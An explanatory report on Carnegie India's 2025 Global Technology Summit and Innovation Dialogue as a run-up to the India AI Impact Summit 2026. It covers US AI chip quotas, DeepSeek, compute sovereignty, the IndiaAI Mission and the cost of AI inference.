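# Carnegie India's Global Technology Summit 2025 and the preparations for the India AI Impact Summit

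## The two events of 2025: hosts, speakers and themes

The Global Technology Summit (GTS) is a conference on technology and geopolitics. Carnegie India, the New Delhi centre of the American think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, hosts it with India's Ministry of External Affairs. The ninth edition took place in New Delhi from 10 to 12 April 2025. On 10 and 11 December, the two hosts held a smaller event in the same series, the Innovation Dialogue, as an official lead-up to the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026.

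Speakers at both events talked about artificial intelligence in roughly three ways. Some treated it as a matter of national power and worried about India's access to it. Others wanted to use it in clinics, farms and classrooms, and a third group asked for common rules and safeguards. The priority Indian officials gave to each view mattered because India was about to set the agenda of a global summit.

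### The hosts

The first summit, in 2016, dealt with the effect of technology on jobs and with how India might balance innovation against regulation, according to The Week's *EAM Jaishankar to address inaugural session of Global Technology Summit* (2025). The organiser apparently held only an Innovation Dialogue in 2024, although it calls the summit annual. The web page for the series, Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit*, offers eight reports, one for each year from 2016 to 2023, and the April 2025 summit was the ninth edition. The summit is for people who think about technology and relations between states, while the Innovation Dialogue brings in more of the engineers, start-ups and venture capitalists who build and finance the technology.

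The arrangement gives the minister, S. Jaishankar, an audience of foreign officials and company executives for an opening speech on India's place in the world, and it gives the ministry's diplomats private meetings without having to convene them as negotiations. Carnegie India (2025), in its report on the April summit, lists two "Track 1.5" dialogues with the United States (private meetings of officials with experts and companies from outside government), one on AI infrastructure and one on pharmaceutical ingredients. On 9 April, the day before the summit, Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri also gave the keynote at a closed forum for Indian, European and American participants, which Carnegie India ran with the German Marshall Fund. Rudra Chaudhuri, Carnegie India's director, wrote in ThePrint's *At the Global Technology Summit, realism meets imagination* that he wanted Americans and Europeans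 to sit together, if only behind closed doors. A think tank can convene such talks without any government having to answer for the outcome.

### The global AI summits

The India AI Impact Summit was the fourth in a series that began with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Britain, in November 2023, which focused on the dangers of the most advanced models. The Seoul summit in May 2024 kept safety as its main focus but added innovation and inclusion, and leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments there. The Paris summit in February 2025, which India co-chaired, widened the agenda to the future of work, innovation and AI in the public interest. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed its closing statement, according to Carnegie India's *2025 Global Technology Summit* (2025); the United States abstained and warned that regulation slows innovation.

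The New Delhi summit emphasized measurable benefits to people, above all in developing countries. According to Carnegie India's report on the December dialogue (2025), the summit had three pillars ("People, Planet, and Progress") and seven working groups: economic growth and social good, access to AI resources, science, human capital, social inclusion, resilience and efficiency, and safe and trusted AI. The first summit was named for safety, which was now the subject of one of the seven groups.

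The Delhi summit ran from 16 to 20 February 2026, though official sources disagree about when it ended. Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes at Bharat Mandapam* (2026), a government release of 20 February, and the state broadcaster News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) both give 20 February as the closing date. *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, from the government's e-governance division, NeGD, gives 16 to 21 February. The extra day was for the exhibition next to the summit. The government closed the exhibition to the public on 19 February, when Prime Minister Narendra Modi formally opened the summit, and extended it to 21 February to compensate (NDTV, 2026).

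### The April summit

The theme in April was *Sambhavna*, a Hindi word for possibility or opportunity. Chaudhuri admitted in ThePrint that friends had found it a strange choice for a year of tariff wars, but argued that upheaval also gives governments a chance to make reforms they have long put off. Chaudhuri also wrote that the organisers chose to focus on the promise of AI "rather than focusing only on the risks". Hopeful summaries of the event may partly reflect that choice by the host.

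Carnegie India reports that 98 speakers took part, 2,002 people came in person over the two public days, and more than 6,400 registered to attend in person or online. More than 180 people joined eight closed-door discussions. These figures are more reliable than those circulated beforehand. In an advance statement carried by The Week, the ministry promised more than 150 speakers and more than 40 public sessions. The agenda in the later report lists 26 sessions, excluding the welcoming and closing remarks.

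| Theme | Public sessions | Among the speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics and partnerships | Opening address; technology partnerships; India–EU and India–US cooperation; the state of the world | S. Jaishankar, external affairs minister; Ajay Kumar Sood, the government's principal scientific adviser; Tarun Chhabra, former technology coordinator at the US National Security Council |
| AI | "AI: A Reality Check"; DeepSeek; the promise of AI; AI and energy; India's AI summit | Nandan Nilekani, chairman and co-founder of the IT company Infosys; S. Krishnan, secretary at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY); Stefan Schnorr, state secretary at Germany's digital ministry |
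| Digital public infrastructure | Climate change; experience in six countries; the role of companies | Noureddine Boutayeb, on Morocco's system; Rosemary Kisembo, head of Uganda's identity authority |
| Data protection | Draft rules under India's 2023 data protection law | Bhuvnesh Kumar, additional secretary at MeitY |
| Cybersecurity | AI as a help and a threat to cyber defence | M. U. Nair, India's national cybersecurity coordinator; Ernst Noorman, Dutch cyber ambassador |
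| Space | Security norms and partnerships | Marjolijn van Deelen, EU special envoy for space; Anupam Ray, India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament |
| Trade | Tariffs; a ministerial conversation | Piyush Goyal, commerce and industry minister |

Nine of the 26 sessions were about AI, counting a video message on AI governance from Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology. One panel was about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) had nearly matched leading American models at a fraction of the cost.

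The coming AI summit was a smaller theme. Krishnan, whose ministry led the preparations, gave a keynote on it, then joined a panel with the French digital ambassador Henri Verdier, Sunil Abraham of Meta and Nitarshan Rajkumar, a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. There was also a closed brainstorming session on 10 April.

Indian speakers repeatedly brought digital public infrastructure (DPI) into discussions of AI. The term covers shared digital systems for identity, payments and data exchange on which both governments and companies build services. The standard examples, Aadhaar and the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), are both Indian. Aadhaar is a national identity number that the state links to a person's fingerprints and iris scans, so that a bank or welfare office can check who someone is without keeping its own register. UPI lets a customer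 of one bank pay a customer of another by phone, even if they use different apps. Anyone may build competing services on either system.

Other countries, including Morocco, have drawn on India's model. Boutayeb said at the summit that Morocco has enrolled 22 million people in its digital identity system and used it to give 11 million free medical coverage since 2022. Panelists from Africa and the Caribbean spoke more openly about problems, including systems that do not connect with each other and dependence on a single vendor. Nilekani, the founding chairman of the authority behind Aadhaar, and Krishnan both presented DPI as the foundation on which India could spread AI.

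The organiser's backers were well represented on the panels. Tata Trusts was the "philanthropy partner", and the eleven "summit partners" were Amazon, Google, IBM, LinkedIn, Mastercard, Meta, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Salesforce, SAP and Tata Consultancy Services. According to the agenda, every summit partner except Qualcomm had an employee on a panel. IBM had one on the DeepSeek panel, and Google and Mastercard each had one on the panel about AI and cybersecurity. Four of the seven speakers on "The Promise of Artificial Intelligence", which covered regulation, worked for summit partners (Salesforce, Microsoft, LinkedIn and Tata Consultancy Services), and a fifth came from the EkStep Foundation, a "knowledge partner". Meta and Amazon had two of the five seats on the data protection panel, alongside an official of the ministry responsible for the rules.

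A "consensus" among these speakers is partly a consensus among firms that sell AI or would have to comply with the rules under discussion. Nothing suggests that a sponsor paid for a particular conclusion, and companies of this size would probably have been on such panels even if they weren't sponsors.

### The December dialogue

Carnegie India built the whole December dialogue around the AI summit. More than 200 people took part in the closed sessions, and more than 1,200 followed the public ones online or in person. Carnegie India's event page, *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025* (2025), gives only 11 December as the date because that was the public day. The closed sessions, which began on 10 December, covered AI in healthcare, agriculture and education; cooperation with the United States on infrastructure; safety; and ways for poorer countries to share compute (the chips,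 data centres and power that AI needs).

The event had four public sessions. In the first, Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, and Saurabh Garg, secretary at the statistics ministry, discussed the summit's expected results with Marisa Gerards, the Dutch ambassador. Ghosh and Garg each co-chaired one of the seven working groups. The second session featured four practitioners who had built AI tools for schools, farmers and women's health: Thiago Rached of Letrus, El Mahdi Aboulmanadel of DeepLeaf, Kidist Tesfaye of YeneHealth and Benjamin Mwalimu of Jacaranda Health. In the third, Sunil Wadhwani, the entrepreneur behind the Wadhwani Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke about getting AI to people whom technology usually reaches last. The final panel, on compute, had Shikoh Gitau of Qhala, Raymond Ononiwu of Horus Labs and Raghu Dharmaraju of ARTPARK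 at the Indian Institute of Science. Gitau had also been on the DeepSeek panel in April.

None of the large technology companies from the April list had a speaker in these public sessions. The difference in speakers partly explains why the December discussions focused so much on budgets, local languages and government procurement, and so little on rivalry between great powers.

### How reliable the record is

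Most of the available information about the two events comes from Carnegie India's own reports, which are limited because the host wrote them and because they seldom attribute panel remarks to individuals. In the April summary, for example, "panelists" on the promise of AI call for regulation that matches across borders, but a reader cannot tell whether the call came from the German state secretary, Microsoft's representative, or the whole panel. Reports of keynotes and one-to-one conversations are safer, since only one person could have made the point. Carnegie India has also put recordings of the April sessions online, so readers can check who said what.

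The April report has editing errors too. In "Policy Pathways", the chapter that lists recommendations, the cybersecurity heading is above text about DeepSeek, the first of two DPI headings is above text about cyber norms, and the DeepSeek heading is above text about critical infrastructure. This makes it look as if the DeepSeek panel recommended an Indian cyber command. The later chapter, "Discussion Highlights", matches the agenda and is more reliable. The last pages still contain a designer's placeholder text.

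The figures for online reach are also inconsistent. Carnegie India first gives a total of about 2.7 million video views, including 1.55 million through the news agency ANI. A page later, it gives 592,043 for ANI and two other outlets combined, and a total viewership of over 8 million. The attendance figures are more believable because an organiser can count badges at the door.

Anyone can download the December report from Carnegie India's public page for the series, but a notice inside marks it as strictly confidential and for internal use. Perhaps someone uploaded the wrong file or nobody removed the notice. Either way, the closed sessions were off the record, and participants had reason to expect that nobody would quote them by name. The report gives the organiser's view of those meetings, and there is no independent account to compare it with.

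### The tenth edition

The two hosts held the next summit in New Delhi from 2 to 4 December 2026. Its theme was *Pravaah*, or "flow", meaning the movement of technology, data and ideas across borders. According to IANS's *India to host 10th edition of Global Technology Summit from Dec 2* (2026), the programme had four tracks: security and geopolitics, strategic technology partnerships, AI at scale, and digital governance and society. The ministry expected more than 350 speakers and participants from over 20 countries, with ten closed-door sessions and more than 25 public ones. These are advance figures, and those for April 2025 proved too high.

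Carnegie India emphasised consolidating partnerships while countries rearrange their supply chains in its announcement, *2026 Global Technology Summit* (2026). Jaishankar spoke again on 3 December. Business Standard's *India must be at the table in the AI debate* (2026) reported that a panel on digital sovereignty the same day brought together Anthropic, IBM, Mozilla, the Indian data-centre company Nxtra and a German institute for the study of China.

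## AI as a matter of national power and access to technology

Many speakers in New Delhi thought the important questions about AI were who controls it and who may buy it. India has plenty of engineers and users, but American companies design most of the advanced chips that AI runs on, and the US government decides where they may sell them. On 11 April 2025, two Indian ministers spoke about this kind of dependence. They discussed which partners India should choose and what it could offer them, and neither proposed that India act alone.

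### The ministers' case

In his opening address, Jaishankar said that the United States had fundamentally changed how it deals with the world, and that technology was now central to "Make America Great Again", as it had not been in Donald Trump's first term. By Carnegie India's account, he thought China's technological progress was less dramatic but just as significant. He said Europe's relations with the United States, Russia and China had all come under strain, and StratNews Global's *Two Ts, One Planet* (2025) quoted him as saying it risked going from the best of all worlds to "the most difficult of all worlds". That article names the wrong US vice president, so readers may prefer the recording published with Business Today's *Jaishankar At Global Tech Summit* (2025).

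Jaishankar concluded that governments can no longer separate commerce from security. "Nothing is only trade anymore," he said, according to an ANI report in Punjab Kesari (2025). Governments now consider more sectors sensitive that they once treated as ordinary business. He also described relations between the United States and China as a "Goldilocks problem" for everyone else. He said India would not want the two to clash, or to collaborate deeply if that left India "at the wrong end of it", but he did not expect either power to accommodate that preference.

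India's strengths, he argued, are talent and data, and new technology might let it skip stages of development that other countries went through. But he was sceptical of the slogan that data is the new oil. If it is, he asked, who are the consumers, and where are the refineries? This complicates his claim that data is a strength, because turning data into AI models takes a great deal of compute, most of which is outside India. Engineers can also emigrate, which may be one reason he said that the flow of talent now matters much more in foreign policy.

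Piyush Goyal, the commerce minister, said India was not "encouraging any significant investment coming in from China at all", according to India Seatrade News. Since April 2020, investors from countries that share a land border with India have needed government approval in every sector. China accounts for 0.37 percent of India's foreign direct investment, about $2.5 billion. Goyal preferred to integrate with developed economies "who believe in fair play", according to ANI's *Not too much investment from China* (2025). He also called Trump's new tariffs "a great opportunity for India to reset its trading relations", ThePrint (2025) reported.

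Goyal said that India would keep working within the World Trade Organization but that the organisation needed reform. He also said India had proved right to stay out of RCEP, an Asia-Pacific trade pact that includes China, according to the press release in Tax Management India's *Union Minister of Commerce & Industry Shri Piyush Goyal delivers Keynote Address* (2025). He said he would not sacrifice India's interests to rush talks with the United States and Europe, and he complained that Europe was burdening trade deals with climate rules.

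Some at the summit were less wary of China. The closing panel of diplomats and foreign policy experts suggested a "reset" between India and China through cooperation in manufacturing, technology and green energy. Carnegie India does not say who proposed it.

### The American chip quotas

Both ministers were seeking closer ties with the United States, which had just limited India's access to AI chips. In January 2025, days before President Joe Biden left office, the US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likened the tiers to first class, coach and no ticket. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), eighteen countries in the first tier could buy advanced chips without a licence. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, could buy effectively none.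 All the others, including India, were in the second tier and could buy chips within limits.

The Commerce Department gave each tier-two country a total quota of 790 million for 2025 to 2027, measured in "total processing performance", a rating of how much calculation a chip can do. Rhodium Group estimates that this equals roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Less powerful chips such as Nvidia's H20 did not count toward the quota.

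The quota limited total performance, so it covered fewer chips as each chip became more powerful. An H100 used about 15,800 of the 790 million allowed. *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* (Chaudhuri and Mohanty, 2025) reports that an American semiconductor executive told the Track 1.5 dialogue in April that India would reach its limit at roughly 17,000 next-generation chips. That implies about 46,500 per chip, nearly three times the figure for an H100.

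Chips for data-centre operators approved as "validated end users" did not count towards the host country's quota, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). To be approved, an operator had to meet requirements on cybersecurity, supply chains and staff. The large American cloud companies could therefore have built data centres in India without using India's quota of 50,000 chips, but they could have placed no more than 7 percent of their data-centre capacity in any one tier-two country. The semiconductor executive expected this cap to affect companies that already had a lot of capacity in India.

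India's best argument against the rule was probably that the quota ignored population. Switzerland, with about 9 million people, had the same allowance as India, with more than 1.4 billion. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) objected more broadly to a "two-tiered world order" in which a few countries would dominate the rest, and predicted that the rule would probably fail and might even backfire.

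Tarun Chhabra, the former National Security Council official, defended the rule's purpose in a conversation at the April summit. He said it was mainly meant to stop China from getting advanced computing through third countries and to address worries about subsidised AI infrastructure in the Gulf, not to hold back India. CSIS described the same worry, that cloud companies go where power is cheap and incentives are generous, and that governments there may not be reliably aligned with the United States.

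This plausibly explains the motive for the rule, but the Indian complaint was about its effect. If the main worries were smuggling to China and subsidies in the Gulf, the rule could have treated India differently from Saudi Arabia, but it placed both in tier two with the same quota.

### What the Track 1.5 dialogue asked for

Trump and Modi launched TRUST, the successor to an earlier technology framework called iCET, at the White House on 13 February 2025. It includes a commitment to reliable supply chains for semiconductors and critical minerals, according to *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* (Bhandari 2025). The two leaders also promised a "roadmap" for bringing American AI infrastructure to India, removing obstacles to financing and powering it, and supporting new models and applications. It was hard to see how this would work under the chip quotas Trump had inherited from Biden.

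Participants in the Track 1.5 dialogue discussed the roadmap on 10 April. Chaudhuri and Mohanty report general agreement that the rule's purpose was sound but that Washington should revise it. They recommended basing quotas on a country's population, AI use and "friendliness" to the United States. They also recommended simplifying the paperwork, since most of the companies concerned already had safeguards against smuggling. They wanted a better position for India within the quota system and did not ask Washington to abolish it.

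Electricity was another obstacle. Participants complained of poor distribution, too little variety in supply and caps on the use of green energy. They suggested special zones with stable transmission, geothermal power, American natural gas, and incentives for the manufacturer BHEL to build transformers, which were in short supply. They thought small nuclear reactors would not help soon because they were too expensive and would take six or seven years. Participants in a closed session on nuclear cooperation the same day, however, called such reactors critical to India's AI goals. Both groups could be right, since the first was thinking about the next few years and the second about the longer term. But India first had to change its law on liability for nuclear accidents, as Jaishankar acknowledged.

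American companies wanted many of the other things requested of India. Industry representatives objected to draft Indian rules that would require some data to stay in the country. Participants also wanted a single office to approve data centres and energy investments, simpler financial requirements, and loans from public banks for high-end chips. Some thought developers should be more open about their training data, but the group preferred certifying that an AI system is fair or fit for a particular use over requiring developers to disclose the data, which would have suited the companies that build the models.

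The quotas never took effect in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, and the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the rule in the meantime, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025). The administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. The talks in New Delhi probably had little to do with the decision, since many other countries and the chip industry had the same complaint.

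The end of the rule removed a limit on India but did not guarantee it access. In December 2025, Chaudhuri was cautiously optimistic about a new framework Washington was considering, according to The Tribune's *India's approach to AI rooted in public benefit rather than fear-driven regulation*. At that month's closed session on cooperation with the United States, participants said ministries and companies were making progress but the work might stall without approval from higher up.

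Companies still went ahead with large orders. At the India AI Impact Summit, the Indian firm Yotta announced plans to install about 21,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips at a single facility, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026). If the semiconductor executive meant Blackwell chips, that facility alone would have exceeded the national quota, unless Yotta had obtained its own approval.

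### DeepSeek and the problem of trust

DeepSeek's success suggested that a country might not need so many chips. The panel on the Chinese company took it as evidence that a competitive model can be built with a limited budget, local talent and little compute. Panelists said that people in Africa had celebrated it for this reason. They contrasted China, where many companies release a wide range of models, with the United States, which relies on a few rich companies with closed systems. In a conversation about AI the same day, Nandan Nilekani called DeepSeek an example of frugal innovation under constraints.

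The panel wanted India to put innovation ahead of "excessive regulation", overhaul its national AI programme and fund it properly, and judge AI by real-world results instead of benchmark scores. It also recommended expanding India's compute and backing promising start-ups over the long term, as China does with its "national champions". So even the panelists most impressed by DeepSeek's low costs thought India needed more chips; a model that is cheap by American standards can still be expensive for an Indian start-up.

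The panelists also called for closer cooperation between civilian developers and the armed forces so that the military could adopt AI faster. The summary refers to an "AI arms race" and to breaking down institutional barriers, but it gives no examples of the systems the panelists had in mind. It also does not cover the risks of using AI in weapons or military decisions, which makes the recommendation hard to assess.

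Chhabra's concern with DeepSeek was who supplied it. He argued that countries should use trusted suppliers to reduce security risks, and that open-weight models such as Meta's Llama were a viable alternative. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers does not have to send its data to the developer, whether the developer is Chinese or American. But it still has to trust how the developer trained the model, because downloading the parameters does not show whether the model has hidden flaws or political biases.

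Participants in the Track 1.5 dialogue also favoured American open-weight models. Many Indian developers were already adapting such models with their own data, and participants feared these developers would turn to "untrusted but accessible" models if Washington restricted the American ones. They asked for a joint statement of support and a promise that export controls would not apply to open-weight models. Chhabra said there were no plans for such controls, although by then he was a former official. The Diffusion Rule's controls on model weights had covered only advanced closed models. Meta, a summit sponsor with an executive on the TRUST panel, had the most to gain from an endorsement of Llama. The case for relying on American open-weight models also depends on American companies continuing to release models good enough to compete with Chinese ones.

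### How much compute a country needs to own

By December, the discussion had shifted from how to obtain chips to how to pay for them. India's government had made compute cheap for start-ups by guaranteeing demand to the companies that rent it out, which had helped Indian developers build their own language models. But competitive bidding had pushed the price down to 65 rupees (about 70 US cents) an hour for each GPU, the type of chip most used for AI, according to Carnegie India's report on a closed session of infrastructure providers, model developers and AI companies. The contracts lasted only a year, and participants warned that providers could not stay in business on such terms.

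A GPU rented out at that price every hour of the year earns about 570,000 rupees, or a little over $6,000. A top-end AI chip costs several times as much, before electricity and staff, and a provider with a one-year contract cannot count on a second year's income. The providers' complaint seems reasonable, though they have an interest in higher prices. Low prices help the start-ups that rent chips now, but they make investing in the next data centre less attractive.

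Another closed session considered what countries need compute for. Participants said that more than half of the world's capacity is in the United States and less than 5 percent is in the Global South. They thought governments often spend on the wrong thing. Training a leading model takes a huge cluster of chips, but most useful applications need only enough capacity to run a finished model or adapt it to a local task, and some can run on a phone or other small device. Participants added that AI infrastructure also includes power, data centres and applications, and that most countries could make progress on those three.

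Countries still have reasons to train models at home. Language models break text into pieces called tokens, and users typically pay by the token. In one example from the December dialogue, a model with a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens might have only 6,000 to 10,000 for languages like Hindi or Marathi. It then splits words in those languages into more pieces, so a sentence costs more to process than it would in English. A country that runs only foreign models has to accept such design choices. Participants cited Apertus, a model that treats small languages more fairly, as proof that developers can do better.

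Participants disagreed about how much of this infrastructure a country must own. The closed session on compute treated sovereignty as a spectrum, where a government might keep sensitive work on its own machines and rent foreign capacity for the rest, trading some control for lower cost. The public panel on compute, by contrast, concluded that every country should make sovereign compute a national priority or risk becoming a permanent consumer of other countries' models, laws and priorities. But it also rejected a simple choice between sovereign systems and the cloud, and advised governments to work out what they need compute for before they buy it. The disagreement was therefore more about priorities than about whether to use foreign technology.

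The cost of full independence is an argument for the more flexible position. Few countries can make advanced chips, and a government that spends its budget on an underused training cluster has less left for electricity or skilled staff. But renting computing power is safe only while the supplier and its government are willing to continue, and the Diffusion Rule had just shown how quickly the terms could change.

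### Pax Silica and the 2026 panel on sovereignty

India moved closer to the American supply chain in February 2026. Electronics minister Ashwini Vaishnaw signed the Pax Silica declaration on 20 February alongside US Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg, according to The Asia Group, an advisory firm. Pax Silica, a US-led group, covers critical minerals, semiconductors, advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure, and aims to reduce dependence on China. The two governments also announced an "AI Opportunity Partnership", which builds on TRUST. They pledged regulation that favours growth and said they would explore joint work on energy, minerals, data centres and shared access to processors.

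This was close to what the Track 1.5 dialogue had requested ten months earlier, but the pledges to explore joint work did not guarantee a supply of chips. The leader of the American delegation, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI and invited partners to build "real AI sovereignty" with components of the American technology stack.

India did not rely solely on this relationship. The Asia Group describes India's position as hedging and points to its separate mineral deals with Argentina, Chile and Zambia. At the February summit, the Indian company Sarvam AI also presented a 105-billion-parameter model that handles 22 Indian languages, and the government planned to buy 20,000 more high-end GPUs.

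The same questions came up at the tenth Global Technology Summit, in the panel on digital sovereignty on 3 December 2026. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, chief global affairs officer at the American AI company Anthropic, said that India must be part of a debate that is too often only about the United States and China. According to Business Standard, he also accepted that democratic countries may sometimes need export controls to keep their lead in AI. He reasoned that a model that can find flaws in software can also help someone exploit them. This is a serious argument for controls, but Anthropic would benefit if such controls held back its Chinese competitors.

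Kishore Balaji of IBM described sovereignty as control and choice for customers and governments. He said a fully sovereign stack "may not be possible or even necessary" and that India could combine global infrastructure with its own data, models and talent. Ashish Arora, who runs the data-centre company Nxtra, expected much of India's new capacity to serve customers abroad, so India would have to stay open to foreign technology, with tighter controls for sectors such as defence and banking.

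Linda Griffin of Mozilla, which makes the open-source Firefox browser, wanted governments to consider the cost of switching suppliers before they commit to one. "Closed systems create dependencies; open systems create capacity," she said. The ability to switch protects well against a company that raises its prices or withdraws a product. It helps less against export controls, which could apply to every American supplier at once. Even then, a government would find it hard to take back an open-weight model that Indian developers had already downloaded.

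## The case for putting deployment and public benefit first

S. Krishnan, the most senior civil servant at MeitY, spoke on 12 April 2025, the last day of the Global Technology Summit. He treated chips mostly as a means to an end. Carnegie India reports that he described the earlier global AI summits as moving from worries about safety toward tangible, positive results, and he wanted the Delhi summit to continue in that direction. He hoped it would show working innovations, tackle shortages of compute and talent, support start-ups, and let countries share real examples of AI helping people.

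Krishnan called AI a "Y2K moment" for India's IT industry, according to ThePrint's *Y2K moment, India looking to lead the global AI race* (2025). In the late 1990s, foreign companies hired Indian firms to fix software that could not handle the year 2000, and the industry grew by applying technology that others had invented. Krishnan saw a similar opening in AI for ministries and companies. He also wanted India to lead on behalf of the Global South and see AI deployed there, as The Tribune's *Besides domestic deployment, India wants to see AI usage in Global South* reported. He said, "Regulation should not be about guardrails that throttle opportunity," and thought it should enable safe use on a large scale.

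The best argument for this view is that even an imperfect tool may greatly help people who would otherwise have nothing. Farmers who cannot reach an agricultural adviser and patients who live hours from a clinic are usually in that position, and every year of delay keeps them there. Developers also learn less while they wait. At a closed session in December, AI companies and infrastructure providers pointed out that the model behind ChatGPT had existed for more than a year before its public release, and that it improved quickly once people used it. They recommended starting with small pilots, correcting problems quickly and then expanding.

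The argument is weaker where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. For example, a farmer without an adviser relies on habit, which may be better than following confident advice to spray the wrong chemical.

### India's AI Mission

The IndiaAI Mission is the government's main tool for spreading AI. The cabinet approved it in March 2024 with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.1 billion), according to the OECD. It subsidises compute, runs a dataset platform called AIKosh, trains students, and supports applications and Indian foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to particular tasks. In his keynote, Krishnan credited the Mission with 15,000 GPUs, more than 300 open datasets and over 900 applications.

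The first two numbers have since grown substantially. The Mission originally planned for at least 10,000 GPUs. By February 2026 it had more than 38,000, and AIKosh had more than 9,500 datasets and 273 models, according to the government's Press Information Bureau. Some of the 15,000 GPUs that Krishnan counted may still have been on order. Providers had until 7 August 2025 to install the chips they had agreed to supply that February, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* (2025).

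The 900 applications are harder to interpret, because "applications" can mean software or requests for support. The Mission had approved only 30 applications by July 2025, according to another Press Information Bureau document, so Krishnan was probably counting proposals. India evidently has far more ideas for public AI than services in operation. In August 2026 the government reported 62 prototypes and 20 deployed solutions, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). A week earlier, a minister told parliament that the Mission had identified 762 possible uses of AI across 62 ministries, ANI reported in *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026).

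The number of chips is also a poor measure of how much people use them. The government has approved about 9.3 million hours of GPU time for 237 subsidised projects. If all 38,000 GPUs ran around the clock, they would supply that much in about ten days. This suggests that a shortage of chips isn't the only thing holding projects back, though it is not a true utilisation rate, since the developers of foundation models may have separate allocations.

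Compute subsidies take more than 40 percent of the Mission's budget, according to an estimate by Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, cited in Sahdev's *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026). Sahdev argues that chips get cheaper without India's help, and that the country's real advantage is the data it could gather in its many languages. This argument is persuasive over a decade, but less so for a start-up that needs to train a model this year. The World Economic Forum (2026) also lists a lack of open, AI-ready datasets as an obstacle to public-interest AI in India, along with weak ways of finding the most valuable uses and a lack of safe environments for testing.

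### Whether enabling rules are enough

After his keynote, Krishnan joined Sunil Abraham, Henri Verdier and Nitarshan Rajkumar on the panel "India's AI Summit: The Road Ahead". The panelists wanted regulation to enable deployment, not just constrain it. They also wanted the summit to focus on a few sectors, include African countries, and value measurable impact over symbolic investment.

Verdier, the French ambassador, added that innovation alone does not guarantee progress. He thought governance had to ensure that AI serves "existential needs" such as health, agriculture and education. Krishnan wanted AI in the same sectors, so the two men differed less about aims than about how much removing obstacles would achieve. Many of the people Krishnan wanted to help cannot pay for AI products, and companies tend to build for customers who can.

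Participants in a closed session on healthcare in December gave examples that support Verdier's argument. They named tropical diseases, mental health in developing countries and preventable childhood disabilities as areas where AI could do a great deal of good but companies have little commercial reason to try. They suggested that governments favour such products in procurement and pay for the data these products need. None of this requires tight restrictions on AI, and Krishnan could accept all of it, since his ministry already subsidises developers. But a government would still have to choose what to support, as well as avoid holding developers back.

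"If you chase investment numbers, you won't get enough conversions," Krishnan said, and he promised a summit about real commitments. Ten months later, a Fortune report by Nolan (2026), *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, credited the event in its headline with "a $200 billion boost". That is the kind of number Krishnan had warned about, though some of the money may build things that farmers and patients eventually use.

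### Nilekani's reality check

Nandan Nilekani agreed that India should concentrate on using AI, but was less sure that it would be easy. In his keynote on 11 April, "AI: A Reality Check", he said the hype was unprecedented and that making AI useful to everyone was proving far harder than expected.

One reason is that people now intend to let machines make decisions. A person can catch a mistake in information from software before acting on it, but when the software itself decides who gets a loan or a benefit, the mistake takes effect. Nilekani thought people forgive such errors less readily than human ones. In remarks quoted in Entrepreneur India's *The hype levels are unprecedented… we need a reality check on AI*, he said that hundreds of thousands die in ordinary car accidents, but if a self-driving car kills one person, its maker goes back to the drawing board for two years. He also said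 that an error rate of even 1 or 2 percent damages a company that puts its brand behind an AI product.

Nilekani presented this double standard as a fact about public attitudes, but it makes some sense, because a flawed model can give the same bad advice to every village that uses it, whereas a bad human adviser misleads only one.

Nilekani expected the public sector to have the hardest time adopting AI. He said that ministries and departments are territorial and do not share data, which AI depends on. A crop service, for example, might need weather forecasts, soil tests, land records and market prices, and its developer may have to negotiate with a different office for each. He expected adoption to take 10 to 15 years generally, but thought India could move faster because it already had digital public infrastructure and people could speak to AI in their own languages. He recommended narrow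 uses that improve what people can already do.

According to The Hindu's *AI turning out harder to implement at scale than thought*, he said nobody "should lose sleep" if India does not build its own models, since developers can replace an old model whenever a better one appears. The Mission has nevertheless selected 20 Indian foundation models for support. His approach relies on someone else continuing to build better models and letting Indians use them, the dependence that worried the ministers.

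### What one rupee per inference means

Nilekani wanted the cost of AI to fall to "one rupee per inference", or about one US cent. An inference is one use of a finished model, such as answering a question. The Hindu noted that only models with few parameters were that cheap.

A farm-advice service with 16 million users would answer 832 million questions a year if each farmer asked one a week. If each question took one inference and each inference cost one rupee, answering them would cost 832 million rupees a year, or about $9 million. That is 52 rupees per farmer, and about 4 percent of the AI Mission's yearly budget if the government spreads the money evenly over five years.

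A spoken question would probably cost more, because the system may have to turn speech into text, look up relevant information, write an answer and turn it into speech. If each of these four steps cost a rupee, the yearly bill would rise to about 3.3 billion rupees, or 16 percent of the Mission's average yearly budget. These figures exclude staff, data collection and phone charges.

In February 2026, Nilekani said the cost still had to "drop dramatically" and that a query costing 500 rupees "or something" would not work (Lokmat Times, *Cheaper AI inference and open architectures essential for mass adoption*, 2026). He probably chose the number for effect. At that price, the same 832 million questions would cost 416 billion rupees a year, four times the Mission's five-year budget.

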